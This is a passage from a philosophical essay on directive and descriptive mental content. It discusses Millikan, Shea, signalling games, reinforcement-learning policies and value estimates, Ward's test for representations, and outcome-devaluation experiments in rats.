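1. A state is a representation if and only if it stands between a producer and a consumer whose functions fit together in the right way.
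2. Whenever this is so, (a) some condition in the world has to figure in the explanation of how the consumer has done its job, and (b) the representation has the function of making the consumer produce some effect.
3. If (a) holds, the representation describes that condition.
4. If (b) holds, the representation directs the consumer to produce that effect.

It follows that every representation must have both kinds of content. But Millikan wants beliefs to be purely descriptive and desires purely directive. Artiga adds that this result undercuts what he takes to be the main reason for believing in pushmi-pullyu representations, that they explain how directive content began. If the two kinds of content can never separate, the theory cannot explain how purely directive representations arose. A simpler theory, on which basic signals have only descriptive content, would do no worse. He leaves open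 whether Millikan's followers should give up pushmi-pullyu representations or revise the rest of the theory.

The natural reply is that (b) is false of beliefs, since a belief about an umbrella doesn't have the function of making anyone do any particular thing. Artiga answers with the example of beavers, which warn one another of danger by splashing the water with their tails. Suppose beavers responded to a splash in many ways: some hid, some fled, and others attacked the predator, guarded the burrow, or stopped to think. The theory could still give the splash the content "danger", because each of these responses is useful only when a predator is near. But to do so, it would have to specify which responses count. The splash would then have the function of producing one of a definite set of responses, so by step 4 it would direct the beavers to respond in one of those ways.

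Restricting step 4 to simple representations does not satisfy him either. The restriction would need an objective property that explains why simple representations have an extra kind of content. Simplicity cannot be that property, since Millikan also counts some human intentions and sentences as two-sided.

### Which premise to reject

Millikan has replied that the argument misdescribes her theory and leaves out central features of it that are incompatible with the conclusion. She therefore disputes the opening premises, about what a representation is and how it gets descriptive content.

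Step 4 also looks vulnerable. Her 1995 definition requires a directive representation to guide its consumer towards a result, as a blueprint does. The umbrella belief does not guide anyone towards the result "either fetch the umbrella, or lend it to a neighbour, or draw a conclusion about Susan", because an instruction to do any one of the things a belief might lead to does not help anyone choose among them. Artiga can insist that a very vague directive is still a directive, but then it is hard to see what calling beliefs directive adds to saying that they affect behaviour.

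Bauer accepts for the sake of argument that Artiga is right about the conflict, but disputes what follows from it. He thinks the case for pushmi-pullyu representations never depended on a particular theory of content. They explain how an organism can fit its behaviour to changing surroundings without inference, as primitive organisms plainly do. If Millikan's theory of content cannot accommodate them, he argues, the theory is inadequate, and the premises to give up are those Artiga takes as its core. But his defence is narrower than the original claim. He sees little or no use for the notion in human thought and language or in the signals of complex animals. He also regards such states as borderline cases of representation at best, because they take no part in the usual kind of inference.

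### Shea's criterion

The hen's call and the beaver's splash involve little machinery. In a brain, many states affect one another before the animal moves, and it may be impossible to single out one producer and one consumer. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, therefore starts from the whole system and its task functions. Task functions are outcomes, such as staying upright, that the system reliably reaches across a range of circumstances and that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival has reinforced.

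Suppose an internal state $R$ correlates with a condition $C$, and the correlation directly helps to explain how the system achieves such an outcome. What kind of content $R$ has depends on how it helps:

- $R$ has the directive content "produce $C$" if the explanation relies on $R$ producing $C$.
- $R$ has the descriptive content "$C$ obtains" if the explanation relies on $C$ obtaining when $R$ occurs, and this part of the explanation does not go through $R$ producing $C$.

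As Shea puts it informally, a directive state would have no point if $C$ already obtained, whereas a descriptive state is useful because $C$ obtains or is about to. The last clause of the second definition keeps Artiga's conclusion from following immediately. A state that causes an animal to get sugar also raises the probability that the animal will have sugar, but that alone should not make the state descriptive.

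A single state can be both directive and descriptive. When a person holds out their right arm, the brain's command to the arm is directive because its role is to make the arm go up. Other parts of the motor system respond to the same command by tensing muscles in the legs and pelvis before any sensory feedback arrives. This tensing keeps the person upright only if the arm is about to rise. The response would work equally well if the state merely detected some other sign that the arm was going up, so the command also has the descriptive content that the arm will shortly be up.

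The criterion also allows states with only one kind of content. Some models of motor control use a copy of the command to compute a separate estimate of where the limb will be. The estimate is descriptive, and the command is purely directive. The difference between having one kind of content and having both is fairly subtle, since it depends on whether a later mechanism uses the command itself or first converts it into something else.

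Shea finds a clearer separation in a network described by Mante and colleagues, which chooses left or right by a stimulus's colour in some contexts and by its motion in others. One internal state correlates with the colour and motion, and a second with which of them currently matters. Together they determine a third, which drives the choice. The first two are descriptive and the third is directive. The third also correlates with the stimulus being mostly red or moving mostly to the left. But other states correlate more closely with the colour, the motion and the context, so this extra correlation adds nothing to the explanation of how the network succeeds.

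Shea makes the same point against Artiga. The disjunction "hide, or flee, or attack, or guard the burrow, or think" is too miscellaneous to explain why any particular outcome occurs reliably or why it became established. So a state can have descriptive content without directive content. In the numbered argument, Shea rejects the step from having some range of effects to directing them, and he notes that Millikan could give a similar reply. He agrees with her, though, that the honeybee's dance has both descriptive and directive content.

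His answer makes content depend on which explanation of the system is best. That is reasonable when one candidate explanation is a long list of unrelated behaviours, but it may not settle the content of a state that leads to two or three related behaviours.

### Signals in a game

Signalling games leave out biological detail and model the simplest arrangement in which a signal passes from a sender to a receiver. The philosopher David Lewis introduced them in *Convention* (1969). *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) describes the basic version, which has two equally likely states of the world, two signals and two acts. The sender sees the state and chooses a signal, and the receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players receive 1 if the receiver performs it and 0 otherwise.

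The players can learn to communicate without agreeing on anything beforehand. In one model, the sender starts with an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and the receiver starts with an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, the receiver draws one from the urn for the signal sent, and both put their balls back. If the act was right, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from, which makes that choice more probable next time. Repetition can lead them to what Lewis called a signalling system, in which each state has its own signal and each signal produces the right act.

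In such a system, signal 1 occurs only in state 1 and is always followed by act 1, so "state 1 obtains" and "do act 1" are equally good translations of it. Michael Franke's *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* (2012) describes these meanings as hybrids of assertion and directive, and credits Lewis with noticing the problem earlier.

Lewis distinguished the two kinds of signal by who deliberates. A signal is imperative if the sender works out what should be done and the receiver simply does it, and indicative if the sender only reports the state and the receiver works out what to do. As Chen recounts, Simon Huttegger modeled this in 2007 with a game in which each player chooses whether to deliberate as well as what to do. For example, state 1 might be a bird of prey about to strike. The receiver has no time to think, so the players succeed only if the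 sender deliberates and the receiver hides at once. In state 2, a predator is nearby but not yet dangerous, so the sender should just report this and the receiver should take time to choose a sturdy tree. When the players coordinate perfectly, the signal is imperative in state 1 and indicative in state 2.

Franke objected that linguists do not identify imperatives by checking whether anyone deliberated. This objection is weaker for animal signals, which Huttegger also had in mind. Kevin Zollman objected that both of Huttegger's signals give complete information about the state and the act, whereas an indicative should be informative about the state and leave the act open, and an imperative should do the reverse.

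### Counting bits

Zollman's objection concerns information in the technical sense, which measures how much a signal changes probabilities. If signal $m$ raises the probability of the actual state $s$ from $P(s)$ to $P(s \mid m)$, it carries

$$\log_2 \frac{P(s \mid m)}{P(s)}$$

bits of information about the state. One bit corresponds to a doubling of the probability. The same formula gives the information about the act, with acts in place of states.

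Suppose an animal sentry has a separate warning call for each of four equally likely predators: a hawk, an eagle, a fox and a dog. The other animals hide under a bush from either bird and climb a tree to escape the fox or the dog. The fox call raises the probability of a fox from 1/4 to 1, so it carries $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits about the state. It raises the probability of climbing from 1/2 to 1, so it carries $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit about the act.

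This asymmetry makes the call look more like a description than an order, but it disappears if each predator requires a different response. If four calls match four acts one to one, each call carries 2 bits about the state and 2 bits about the act. The sentry may behave as before, with only the receivers' responses changed.

| Arrangement, with four equally likely predators | Bits about the state | Bits about the act |
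|---|---|---|
| Four calls, two acts | 2 | 1 |
| Four calls, four acts | 2 | 2 |
| Two calls (bird, ground predator), two acts | 1 | 1 |

The raw numbers can also be misleading. In the first arrangement there are only two acts, so a call can carry at most 1 bit about the act. The fox call therefore determines both the state and the act, and it fails Zollman's test for an indicative despite the 2 to 1 ratio. In the third arrangement the numbers are equal, but the call determines the act and leaves open which of two predators is coming, so it passes his test for an imperative.

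If a receiver follows a fixed rule that assigns an act to each signal, the signal determines the act. A signal can leave the act open only if the act also depends on something else, such as chance, the receiver's own observations, or who the receiver is.

In Zollman's game, one sender signals to two receivers, and the right act depends on which receiver is acting as well as on the state. For example, Ann and Ben might share the work of a fishing boat. On calm days Ann should fish and Ben should mend the nets, and on windy days they should swap. The sender can solve the problem by telling both of them "calm" or "windy". Each signal carries 1 bit about the weather but, averaged over the two receivers, none about the act, because one of them responds by fishing and the other by mending. Alternatively, the sender can tell one of them "fish" and the other "mend". These signals carry 1 bit about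 the act and none about the weather, because both are sent every day.

This produces the asymmetry Zollman wanted only if one ignores who receives the signal. Ann fishes only when it is calm, so if she hears "fish" she could infer the weather. If she hears "calm", she is certain to fish. For Ann alone, both kinds of signal carry 1 bit about the weather and 1 bit about her action.

### Marking the difference

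Chen notes that neither game contains anything like the pair "The door is closed" and "Close the door", which concern the same state of affairs but differ in a visible marker. Chen's own game adds one. The world has three parts, each with two possibilities, and a message has two parts. The sender sees the first two parts of the world and the receiver sees the third. The first part determines whether the best act depends on the second part alone or on the second and third together.

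In the equilibria Chen focuses on, each half of the message tracks the corresponding part of the world. One marker then amounts to "this is all you need to act on" and the other to "combine this with what you can see". Chen interprets the first as an imperative marker and the second as an indicative one. Every message carries 2 bits about what the sender sees. A message with the imperative marker also carries 1 bit about the act, while one with the indicative marker carries no information about the act.

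In simulations, players who learned by reinforcement sometimes reached such an equilibrium. About a third of the runs that ended in one of the game's optimal equilibria had separate markers. In the others, one half of the message still tracked a single part of the world, but the other half carried information only when read together with that half. Chen concedes that one could also read the marker as a report on the first part of the world, which would make every message indicative.

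Franke proposes taking the criteria from how linguists distinguish clause types across languages. One of his models separates the two kinds of signal by what they denote, and another separates them by their effect in conversation. The second model can represent the act of giving a directive only if norms evolve together with the meanings.

### What the measures leave out

The number of bits measures how well someone who knew the signal could predict the state and the act, but not whether the signal is wrong. Suppose a predator is near a beaver pond 1% of the time, and 10% of the time when a beaver splashes. A splash that coincides with a predator carries about 3.3 bits about its presence, but nine splashes in ten occur with no predator near. Those nine are errors if a splash means "a predator is near", but the figures fit equally well with it meaning "there is a one in ten chance of a predator".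 In Millikan's theory the nine are false alarms, because beavers respond to splashes only on account of the one in ten that coincides with a predator.

The measures also don't depend on how a correlation arises. A command that makes an arm rise can carry the same number of bits about the arm as a sensor that registers somebody else lifting it, but only the command is directive by Shea's criterion.

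## Whether a learned policy has content, and of which kind

Besides the policy "leave A, stay at B", an animal that has learned it has some way of registering which site it is at and something that makes nuts rewarding. It may also have kept the value estimates from which it learned. If it can pursue different goals at different times, it needs a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as input alongside the state.

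Any of these parts might be a representation. Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, tells the two kinds of content apart by how they fail, descriptive content by being false and directive content by being unsatisfied. For the animal at A, with the best policy and a discount factor of 0.9, the candidates are as follows:

| Part | Example | Proposed content | When it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
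| State encoding | "at A" | Descriptive: the animal is at A | The animal is at B |
| Reward | 0 for walking | Disputed | Disputed |
| Value estimate | 18 | Descriptive: the return to expect from A under the policy | The expected return is some other number |
| Action value | 17.2 for staying | Descriptive, and perhaps directive | The return to expect after staying is some other number |
| Policy entry | "leave" | Directive: leave | The animal fails to leave |
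| Goal input | "be at B" | Directive: be at B | The animal never gets there |

A state encoding can leave things out without being false. Rusanen and colleagues quote the developers of a program whose training requires its internal states to help it predict rewards, values and its own choices, but not to match the true state of the environment. If B had two clearings with equally good nuts, an animal could use one code for both and lose nothing. But using the code for B while at A would be an error, because the animal would stay when it should leave.

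Whether reward has any content is disputed. Rusanen and colleagues deny that a reward signal has satisfaction conditions or indicates some independent feature of the world. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey and not for a cat, and neither animal is mistaken. Their view is convincing for a reward that a designer stipulates, but less so for one that evolved. Suppose nuts taste rewarding to an animal because they nourished its ancestors, and it finds a nut that tastes right but has no food value. On a theory like Millikan's, which derives content from biological function, the reward signal could misrepresent the nut as nourishing.

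If a fallen tree keeps the animal at A, the policy entry "leave" is unsatisfied. An entry can be satisfied and still be bad. If the animal needs a vitamin found only in berries, it can satisfy "leave" by going, but it leaves behind the vitamin it needs. The return measures how good the entry is, which is a different standard from truth or satisfaction. If an entry gives leaving a probability of 0.9, even satisfaction is unclear, since no single choice can comply with a probability or violate it.

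### What an action value is about

Action values predict return and also guide choice, so they seem to have both descriptive and directive content. The value of 17.2 for staying at A can be accurate even if the animal never stays, because it predicts what would follow if the animal did. It is harder to read 17.2 as a directive, because whether to stay also depends on the value of leaving. Leaving is worth 18, so comparing the two values gives the instruction "leave", but if leaving were worth 15, the comparison would give "stay".

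How exact the description must be depends on how it is used. To choose an action, the animal needs only the order of the numbers at each site. Suppose an accident halved both action values at B, to 10 for staying and 8.1 for leaving. The animal would still stay there. But Q-learning also uses the higher number at B to estimate the value of leaving A. While the error lasted, that estimate would be $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, which is less than the 10 the animal can get by staying at A forever. With enough further experience at A, it would learn to stay there. The learning rule depends on the number's size as well as its rank, which is a good reason to treat the number as representing a quantity and the halved number as false.

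However, the rule corrects an estimate using a later estimate, not the true return. In Haas's example, if Monday's weather forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, this kind of learner lowers Monday's figure on Tuesday without waiting for Saturday. Tuesday's forecast may be less accurate than Monday's, but both are still about Saturday.

### Reward, accuracy and the enactivist objection

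Rusanen and colleagues argue that value estimates and forward models are "goal-directed representations", which stand in for the estimated outcomes of action. Because the algorithm's objective is to obtain as much reward as it can, they think its representations should be judged by reward, not by how accurately they depict the world. On their account, a forward model represents possible future states of the algorithm's own formally defined environment, which need not correspond closely to the physical one.

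Their opponents are Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, the view that basic forms of cognition involve no contentful representations. They hold that acts such as chasing and grasping a swirling leaf are directed towards things in the world "yet without representing them". They also hold that nobody has satisfactorily explained how contentful states drive action, and would instead explain action by the reactivation and re-enactment of earlier responses.

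Rusanen and colleagues reply that this objection takes perception as the model for all representation. The standard example is a "fly detector", a cell in a frog's eye that is set off by small dark moving dots. An estimate of future reward, by contrast, concerns something that has not happened yet and may never happen. They add that a human catching a leaf has to combine several senses, coordinate eyes, limbs and posture, and assess untried movements. Repeating what worked in the past may not be enough for this.

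Reward and accuracy are different standards for judging a value estimate. In the two-site example, value iteration finds the best policy while its estimates are still far too low, whereas estimates of 18.5 for A and 19.5 for B, both within 3% of the truth, would keep the animal at A permanently. This difference does not show that accuracy fails to apply, and giving it up would weaken the case against Hutto and Myin, because muscles also contribute more or less to reward and nobody concludes that they represent anything. A stronger reply to the enactivist is that a value estimate predicts a quantity, the prediction can be wrong, and the learner has a procedure for correcting it.

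That reply is not available for a bare policy. REINFORCE and evolutionary search can leave an agent with action tendencies and no value estimates. If the agent has learned only "At A: leave", its behavior can be described as the reactivation of a response that worked before, and it is hard to see what this leaves unexplained. Rusanen and colleagues allow that reactivation may suffice for a fly, which has few actions to choose from.

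### Standards that come from learning

How an agent acquired a policy may supply standards that the entries lack. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) compares two neural networks. AlexNet, from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. DQN, from 2015, plays Atari video games using the pixels on the screen and the score. Both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs, which is enough for agency under the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory. Butlin thinks the theory is too generous, because AlexNet does not pursue anything.

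AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, so it received the correct label after each image, and its answers did not affect which image came next. DQN receives the change in score and the next screen, and its actions affect which screens it receives. Its learning rule can therefore favour an action that scores nothing now but leads to a screen where high scores are possible. The animal's unrewarded walk to B is an action of this kind.

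Butlin grants that both sorts of training produce functions, since each preserves combinations of weights because of their effects, and those combinations then have the function of producing those effects. But he argues that only reinforcement learning gives the whole system a goal and makes its outputs actions selected as means to greater reward. He sets aside questions about representation, but his argument bears on them because it identifies a way for an output to be wrong, namely by failing to serve the goal for which learning selected such outputs.

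On this view, two identical policies can be subject to different standards. Suppose one animal learns "leave A, stay at B" from rewards, and another learns by supervised training to match what the first one does. If the first animal chooses poorly at a third place, it has made a mistake by the standard of reward. If the second animal copies that choice, it does exactly what its training selected for. Butlin concludes that the second animal is not an agent, even if it behaves the same as the first in every state. A system that learned from reward but can no longer learn is still an agent, because its outputs still come from that earlier learning.

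Butlin argues that accounts based on what happens at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither network does much reasoning before it responds. Butlin is replying to the worry that it is odd for the past to matter so much when nothing in present behaviour depends on it. The reply will persuade only those already confident that the two networks differ in the relevant way.

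It is also unclear whether language models trained with GRPO meet Butlin's criteria for agency. In initial training, the probability a model gives a word is a prediction about existing text, and its predictions do not affect the text it sees next. In reinforcement learning, each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so the model seems to qualify as an agent if we treat each token as an action. If we treat the whole response as a single action, the training resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several options gives the most reward and its choices do not change the situation. Butlin says that systems that solve such problems are not generally agents.

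### Ward's test for directive representations

In 2007 the philosopher William Ramsey asked what a state has to do within a system to count as a representation. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) applies this question to states that shape what a system does. Some of these are plainly not representations. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen around the body, but they are not a command to the blood to distribute it. A neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract without representing "contract". Ward calls such states triggers.

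Her test is that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and can do so through different behaviours. A state in a monkey's premotor cortex that leads to grasping passes, because the finger movements vary with the object and the hand's starting position. So does a person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner, which might lead them to the shop, a neighbour's door or the garden. Citing the content of such a state explains how the same outcome comes about in varying conditions. If a state always produces the same behaviour, an ordinary causal explanation is enough.

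"Specific" means roughly that small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. States of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced contribute to throwing a ball, but they do not represent throwing, because they also contribute to many other actions. The different behaviours only need to be possible, so a state that had always produced the same grasp would meet the condition if it would produce a different one after the loss of a finger.

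Ward does not apply the test to learned policies, so the verdicts below extend her view, and she might not accept them.

In the decision process as stated, "leave" is a basic action that the animal can perform in only one way, so the output "leave" is a trigger. The same is true of a game-playing program whose output closes one switch on a joystick. But if "leave" sets off a lower-level system that gets the animal to B by walking when the path is dry and swimming when it is flooded, the output contributes to a constant outcome through different behaviours. One cannot tell from the policy alone whether a single entry does this, because the answer depends on what carries out the action.

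**A whole policy.** "Leave A, stay at B" gets the animal to the nuts by different behaviours at different sites, but that alone doesn't show that it passes. A thermostat keeps a room at one temperature by switching the heating on and off, so it would pass by the same reasoning, and Ward wants to exclude simple regulators. She denies, for example, that the angle of the arms in a Watt governor, which controls the speed of a steam engine, represents how far to open the valve.

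A policy is also a pattern in the animal's responses, whereas the test is about states that cause responses. One could apply the test to whatever stores the policy, such as the weights of a network, but it would be unclear which outcome the weights represent, because the same policy takes the animal to B, gets it nuts and keeps it away from the berries.

**A goal input.** Suppose the animal has a goal-conditioned policy for the two sites:

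| Site | Goal input | Action | Where the animal ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "be at A" | Stay | A |
| A | "be at B" | Leave | B |
| B | "be at A" | Leave | A |
| B | "be at B" | Stay | B |

Given the input "be at B", the animal leaves if it is at A and stays if it is at B, so it ends up at B either way. Changing the input changes where it ends up. Of the three, this one passes Ward's test most clearly. An animal at a given site may also stay or leave, but the site alone doesn't determine where it ends up. Site and goal could formally be merged into a single enlarged state without changing the policy's table. Ward's test would still separate them, because the outcome follows the goal input whichever site the animal starts from.

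A designer's label is not enough to show that a policy has a goal. A network may ignore the input its designer calls the goal, or respond to it properly only from starting points it met in training. To find out, one has to vary the starting point or add an obstacle and see whether the outcome stays the same.

Carolyn Price, on one of the readings Ward considers, has a stricter requirement. The behaviour must serve different functions on different occasions, or there is no goal that needs representing. For example, she holds that a navigation system that only ever guides an animal back to its birthplace has no directive content. An animal whose goal input was always "be at B" would fail this requirement for the same reason. Ward thinks a navigation system like Price's could have directive content if one of its states produced swimming in water and flying in air.

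### In defence of single entries

Those who think that "At A: leave" has directive content can question what counts as one behaviour, since no two departures from A involve exactly the same steps. Ward sees the danger of dividing behaviours this finely, because a heart could then be said to have different behaviours at 80 and 90 beats a minute. She sketches two ways to avoid this. The first lets the purpose of the explanation decide which differences matter, but then the same entry may be a representation for someone studying animal movement and a trigger for someone studying foraging. The second counts two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the state treats them as different, which Ward admits may be circular.

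A defender can also reject Ward's test by appealing to the signalling-game tradition, in which a signal is more directive the more tightly it is linked to one act. This is almost the reverse of Ward's test. She replies that researchers in this tradition assume signals are representations and ask only which kind they are. The heart's contractions are tightly linked to blood flow without being representations, so a tight link cannot be what makes something a representation.

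The defender therefore needs a separate reason to count the entry as a representation, and the best place to look for one is the system that receives the command. Butlin has argued that representations characteristically have active consumers, which are systems that use them and are capable of independent action. On this view, even a very simple device can produce a representation if a suitable system uses it. A "leave" sent to a motor system that could do other things might qualify, whereas a current that turns a wheel would not. Ward notes that Butlin considered a condition on consumers similar to hers but rejected it. The fact that the entry can be unsatisfied does not help the defender, because a heart can also fail to do its job and this doesn't give it content.

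### When the goal shapes the description

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a world model both emerge from the agent's goal, whereas so far we have treated the state as a description of the animal's situation, separate from the reward or goal input. For example, someone crossing a busy road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi there needs to represent which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free.

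Their main example is a walk to the park by one of six routes. If the walker only wants to get there, all six are equivalent and form one group. If the walker also wants coffee on the way, there are two groups, the routes that pass the café and those that don't. They call such groups "telic states", from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

In the formal version, an experience is a sequence of observations and actions, and a policy in a given environment makes some experiences more probable than others. A goal $g$ is a preference ordering over these probability distributions. Two distributions are equivalent, written $\sim_g$, if the agent likes each at least as much as the other. The state representation is the set of all the resulting groups:

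$$\mathcal{S}_g = \Delta(\mathcal{H}) / \sim_g$$

where $\Delta(\mathcal{H})$ is the set of probability distributions over experiences. A telic state is thus a different kind of thing from "at A". It classifies whole courses of experience, although Amir and colleagues add that an agent can estimate from its past which telic state it is in and choose its actions accordingly.

The grouping depends on the goal but does not contain it. A walker who wants to avoid the café divides the six routes into the same two groups as one who wants coffee. Reversing a preference ordering leaves every equivalence in place, so $\mathcal{S}_g$ is identical for two people who want opposite things. To choose between the groups, the walker also needs the ordering.

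This account also still includes plain description. Amir and colleagues assume the agent has a fixed model of its environment, which gives the probability of each observation after any sequence of earlier observations and actions. Without this model, the agent could not work out which experiences a policy would produce, and so could not assign the policy to a group. A walker's goal gives them a reason to ask whether a route passes the café, but the answer depends on the streets, and the walker can get it wrong.

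Real agents cannot detect tiny differences, so Amir and colleagues also count two distributions as equivalent if their chances of a desired result differ by no more than a small margin. This adds a technical difficulty, because the relation no longer divides the distributions into separate groups. With a margin of 0.05, for example, chances of 0.80 and 0.84 are equivalent, and so are 0.84 and 0.88, but 0.80 and 0.88 are not.

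Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, gives a reason to doubt that a person's current goals determine how they divide up their options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she keeps meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", which can lead to a different meal than asking "spicy or not?" would. If her current goals determined the division, it should have disappeared when her beliefs changed.

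Aronowitz contrasts this with an artificial agent that solves hedge mazes. Its designer can fix the reward first and then pick the division of states that leads to the best plans for the least computation. Such a division only reflects the agent's values. She argues that in people the division has other sources and is part of what it is to value something. In one study she cites, people marked where new events began in a film. French speakers tended to mark a change of direction and German speakers did not, in line with how the two languages use verbs of motion. She knows of no experiment on whether past values persist as Masha's do, but thinks they probably do because stored memories are often slow to update.

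If Aronowitz is right, something besides Masha's explicit rewards shapes her choices. But "meat or dairy?" is a question, so it is neither true nor false, and it can't be satisfied as a desire can be. It determines which differences between lunches she considers, but she still needs a preference to choose a lunch.

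## Acting from a stored policy and reasoning from ends to means

Suppose one animal has stored the policy "leave A, stay at B", and another works out each move from what it knows about the two sites. They behave alike as long as the sites stay the same, so we have to change something to tell them apart. For example, the nuts at B might become worthless to each animal, perhaps because it ate some elsewhere and fell ill. Staying at B now earns 0, and nothing else is different.

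### Two ways to choose

A model-free learner performs the action stored for its current site, or compares stored action values, such as 17.2 for staying at A and 18 for leaving. It chooses without information about where an action leads.

A model-based learner stores a model of the world and uses it to compute the consequences of its actions when it has to choose. *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) divides this model into three parts. Transitions specify which state follows each action, outcomes specify what the animal finds there, and utilities specify how desirable each outcome currently is. The reward function of a Markov decision process combines outcomes and utilities. The paper separates them because hunger or illness can change how much an animal wants nuts without changing where the nuts are.

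To choose at A, the animal follows each possible sequence of actions through the model, adds up the discounted utilities, and takes the first step of the best sequence. Its choice can depend on how far ahead it looks. While the nuts are still worth 2, it stays at A if it looks two steps ahead, because staying twice is worth 1.9 and leaving and then staying at B is worth 1.8. If it looks three steps ahead, it leaves, because leaving and then staying at B twice is worth 3.42, while staying at A three times is worth 2.71.

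The number of sequences to search grows quickly with depth. With two actions available at each step, there are eight sequences of three steps but more than a million of twenty. One remedy is pruning, which explores only some of the paths and may miss the best one. An animal that discarded every path with an unrewarded first step would never consider walking to B. The other is caching, which stores long-run values or a policy instead of searching.

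### When the nuts become worthless

The stored policy still takes the animal from A to B and keeps it there, so the animal now gets nothing from either starting point. A planner changes one utility in its model, searches again and switches to "stay at A, leave B", which is worth 10 starting from A and 9 starting from B. The planner has to find out that the nuts are bad, but it can then work out the new policy without visiting either site again.

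A Q-learner does have to go back. Suppose its action values were accurate and its learning rate is 0.5. Each unrewarded step at B multiplies its estimated value of staying there by 0.95, so five steps lower that value from 20 to about 15.5, below the 16.2 for leaving. The animal then walks to A, but its estimated value of leaving A is still 18, so it walks straight back to B.

The successor representation is an intermediate case. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (2026), define it as a summary of the long-range predictive relationships between states. In a version adapted to the two sites, the animal stores how many steps it will spend eating at each site after each action, if it then follows its usual policy. The counts are discounted, like rewards. For "leave A, stay at B" they are:

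| Action | Steps eating at A | Steps eating at B | Value with nuts worth 2 | Value with nuts worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At A: stay | 1 | 8.1 | 17.2 | 1 |
| At A: leave | 0 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| At B: stay | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| At B: leave | 0 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 0 |

The animal gets an action's value by multiplying each food's count by that food's current worth and adding the results. When the nuts lose their worth, staying at A immediately becomes the better choice there. At B, however, both actions have a value of 0. The counts for leaving B are still based on the animal's old habit of walking straight back from A. Once the animal has stayed at A long enough and learned what now follows a walk from B, the count of berry-eating steps for that walk rises to 9, and so does its value.

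A change in the path would be harder to adjust to. If a flood kept the animal at A whenever it tried to leave, the second row would still predict nine discounted steps of nuts, while a planner would only need to correct one transition.

Partial search also gives intermediate results. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a "plan-until-habit" scheme, which searches forward to some depth and uses cached values beyond that. Suppose the animal knows that the nuts are worthless but still has the old cached values of 18 for A and 20 for B. Searching one step ahead changes neither choice. Searching two steps ahead doesn't change the choice at A but leaves the animal undecided at B, and searching three steps ahead corrects both choices.

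### Devaluation in rats

Psychologists ran this kind of test on rats long before anyone described it in terms of world models. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, recount the first such result, which Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave some of them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. Other rats also ate pellets and were made ill, but at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to associate the pellets with illness pressed it less than the others.

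No pellets arrived during the test. If they had, the rats could have learned from them that pressing now led to something nasty, as the Q-learner does at B. Instead, the rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

*Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on this research, sets two criteria for a goal-directed action. The animal must desire the outcome and believe that the action causes it, and the desire and belief must interact "through a process of practical inference". Devaluation tests for the desire. A design that Rescorla used in the 1990s also gives evidence about the belief. His rats could press a lever and pull a chain, one of which earned food pellets and the other a sucrose solution. After he paired one of the foods with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned that food. If they had just come to dislike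 the apparatus, both actions should have declined equally.

"Belief" may suggest more than the experiments show. In *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) require that a goal-directed animal represent the outcome, know how its choices lead to outcomes, and choose according to what the outcomes are worth to it. They leave open whether it does this with concepts, which they define as reusable parts of a thought. A waiter can write "142" to order beef with rice, even though no part of the number stands for beef or rice, and an animal's representation of a lever and its pellets might also lack separate parts for each.

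After extensive training, rats often keep working for food they no longer want, which psychologists call habitual behaviour. But a response can be controlled by a cue without being habitual. *Stimulus control of habits* (2023) reports an experiment in which rats chose their response according to a cue, yet responded less once the outcome had been devalued. An action can therefore depend on both the current state, as every policy entry does, and the value of its outcome.

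### A desire that is out of date

An animal can also pass the test for one action in a sequence and fail it for another. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, for sucrose. Half of the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately after the sucrose session. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats that had received it immediately performed the second action in the sequence less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often.

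Their next experiment gives reason to doubt that the first action was a habit and the second was goal-directed. This time all the rats became ill straight after the sucrose, and half of them then tasted it again, away from the lever and chain. The rats that had tasted it again performed the *first* action less often than the rest. Balleine and colleagues call this incentive learning. On their account, the illness creates an aversion, but the rat discovers how little it now likes sucrose only when it next drinks some.

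A planner that had not made this discovery would behave as the first group did. If the animal at A still assigned the nuts their outdated utility of 2, it could search its model without error and still walk to B. Insensitivity to devaluation is therefore evidence of a stored policy only if the animal has had a chance to find out what the food is now worth.

The second action declined without such a discovery, and Balleine and colleagues attribute this to a Pavlovian process. An animal produces Pavlovian responses automatically when it expects food, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated. If Balleine and colleagues are right, the action that responded fastest to devaluation need not have involved any reasoning from ends to means.

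### When habits take over

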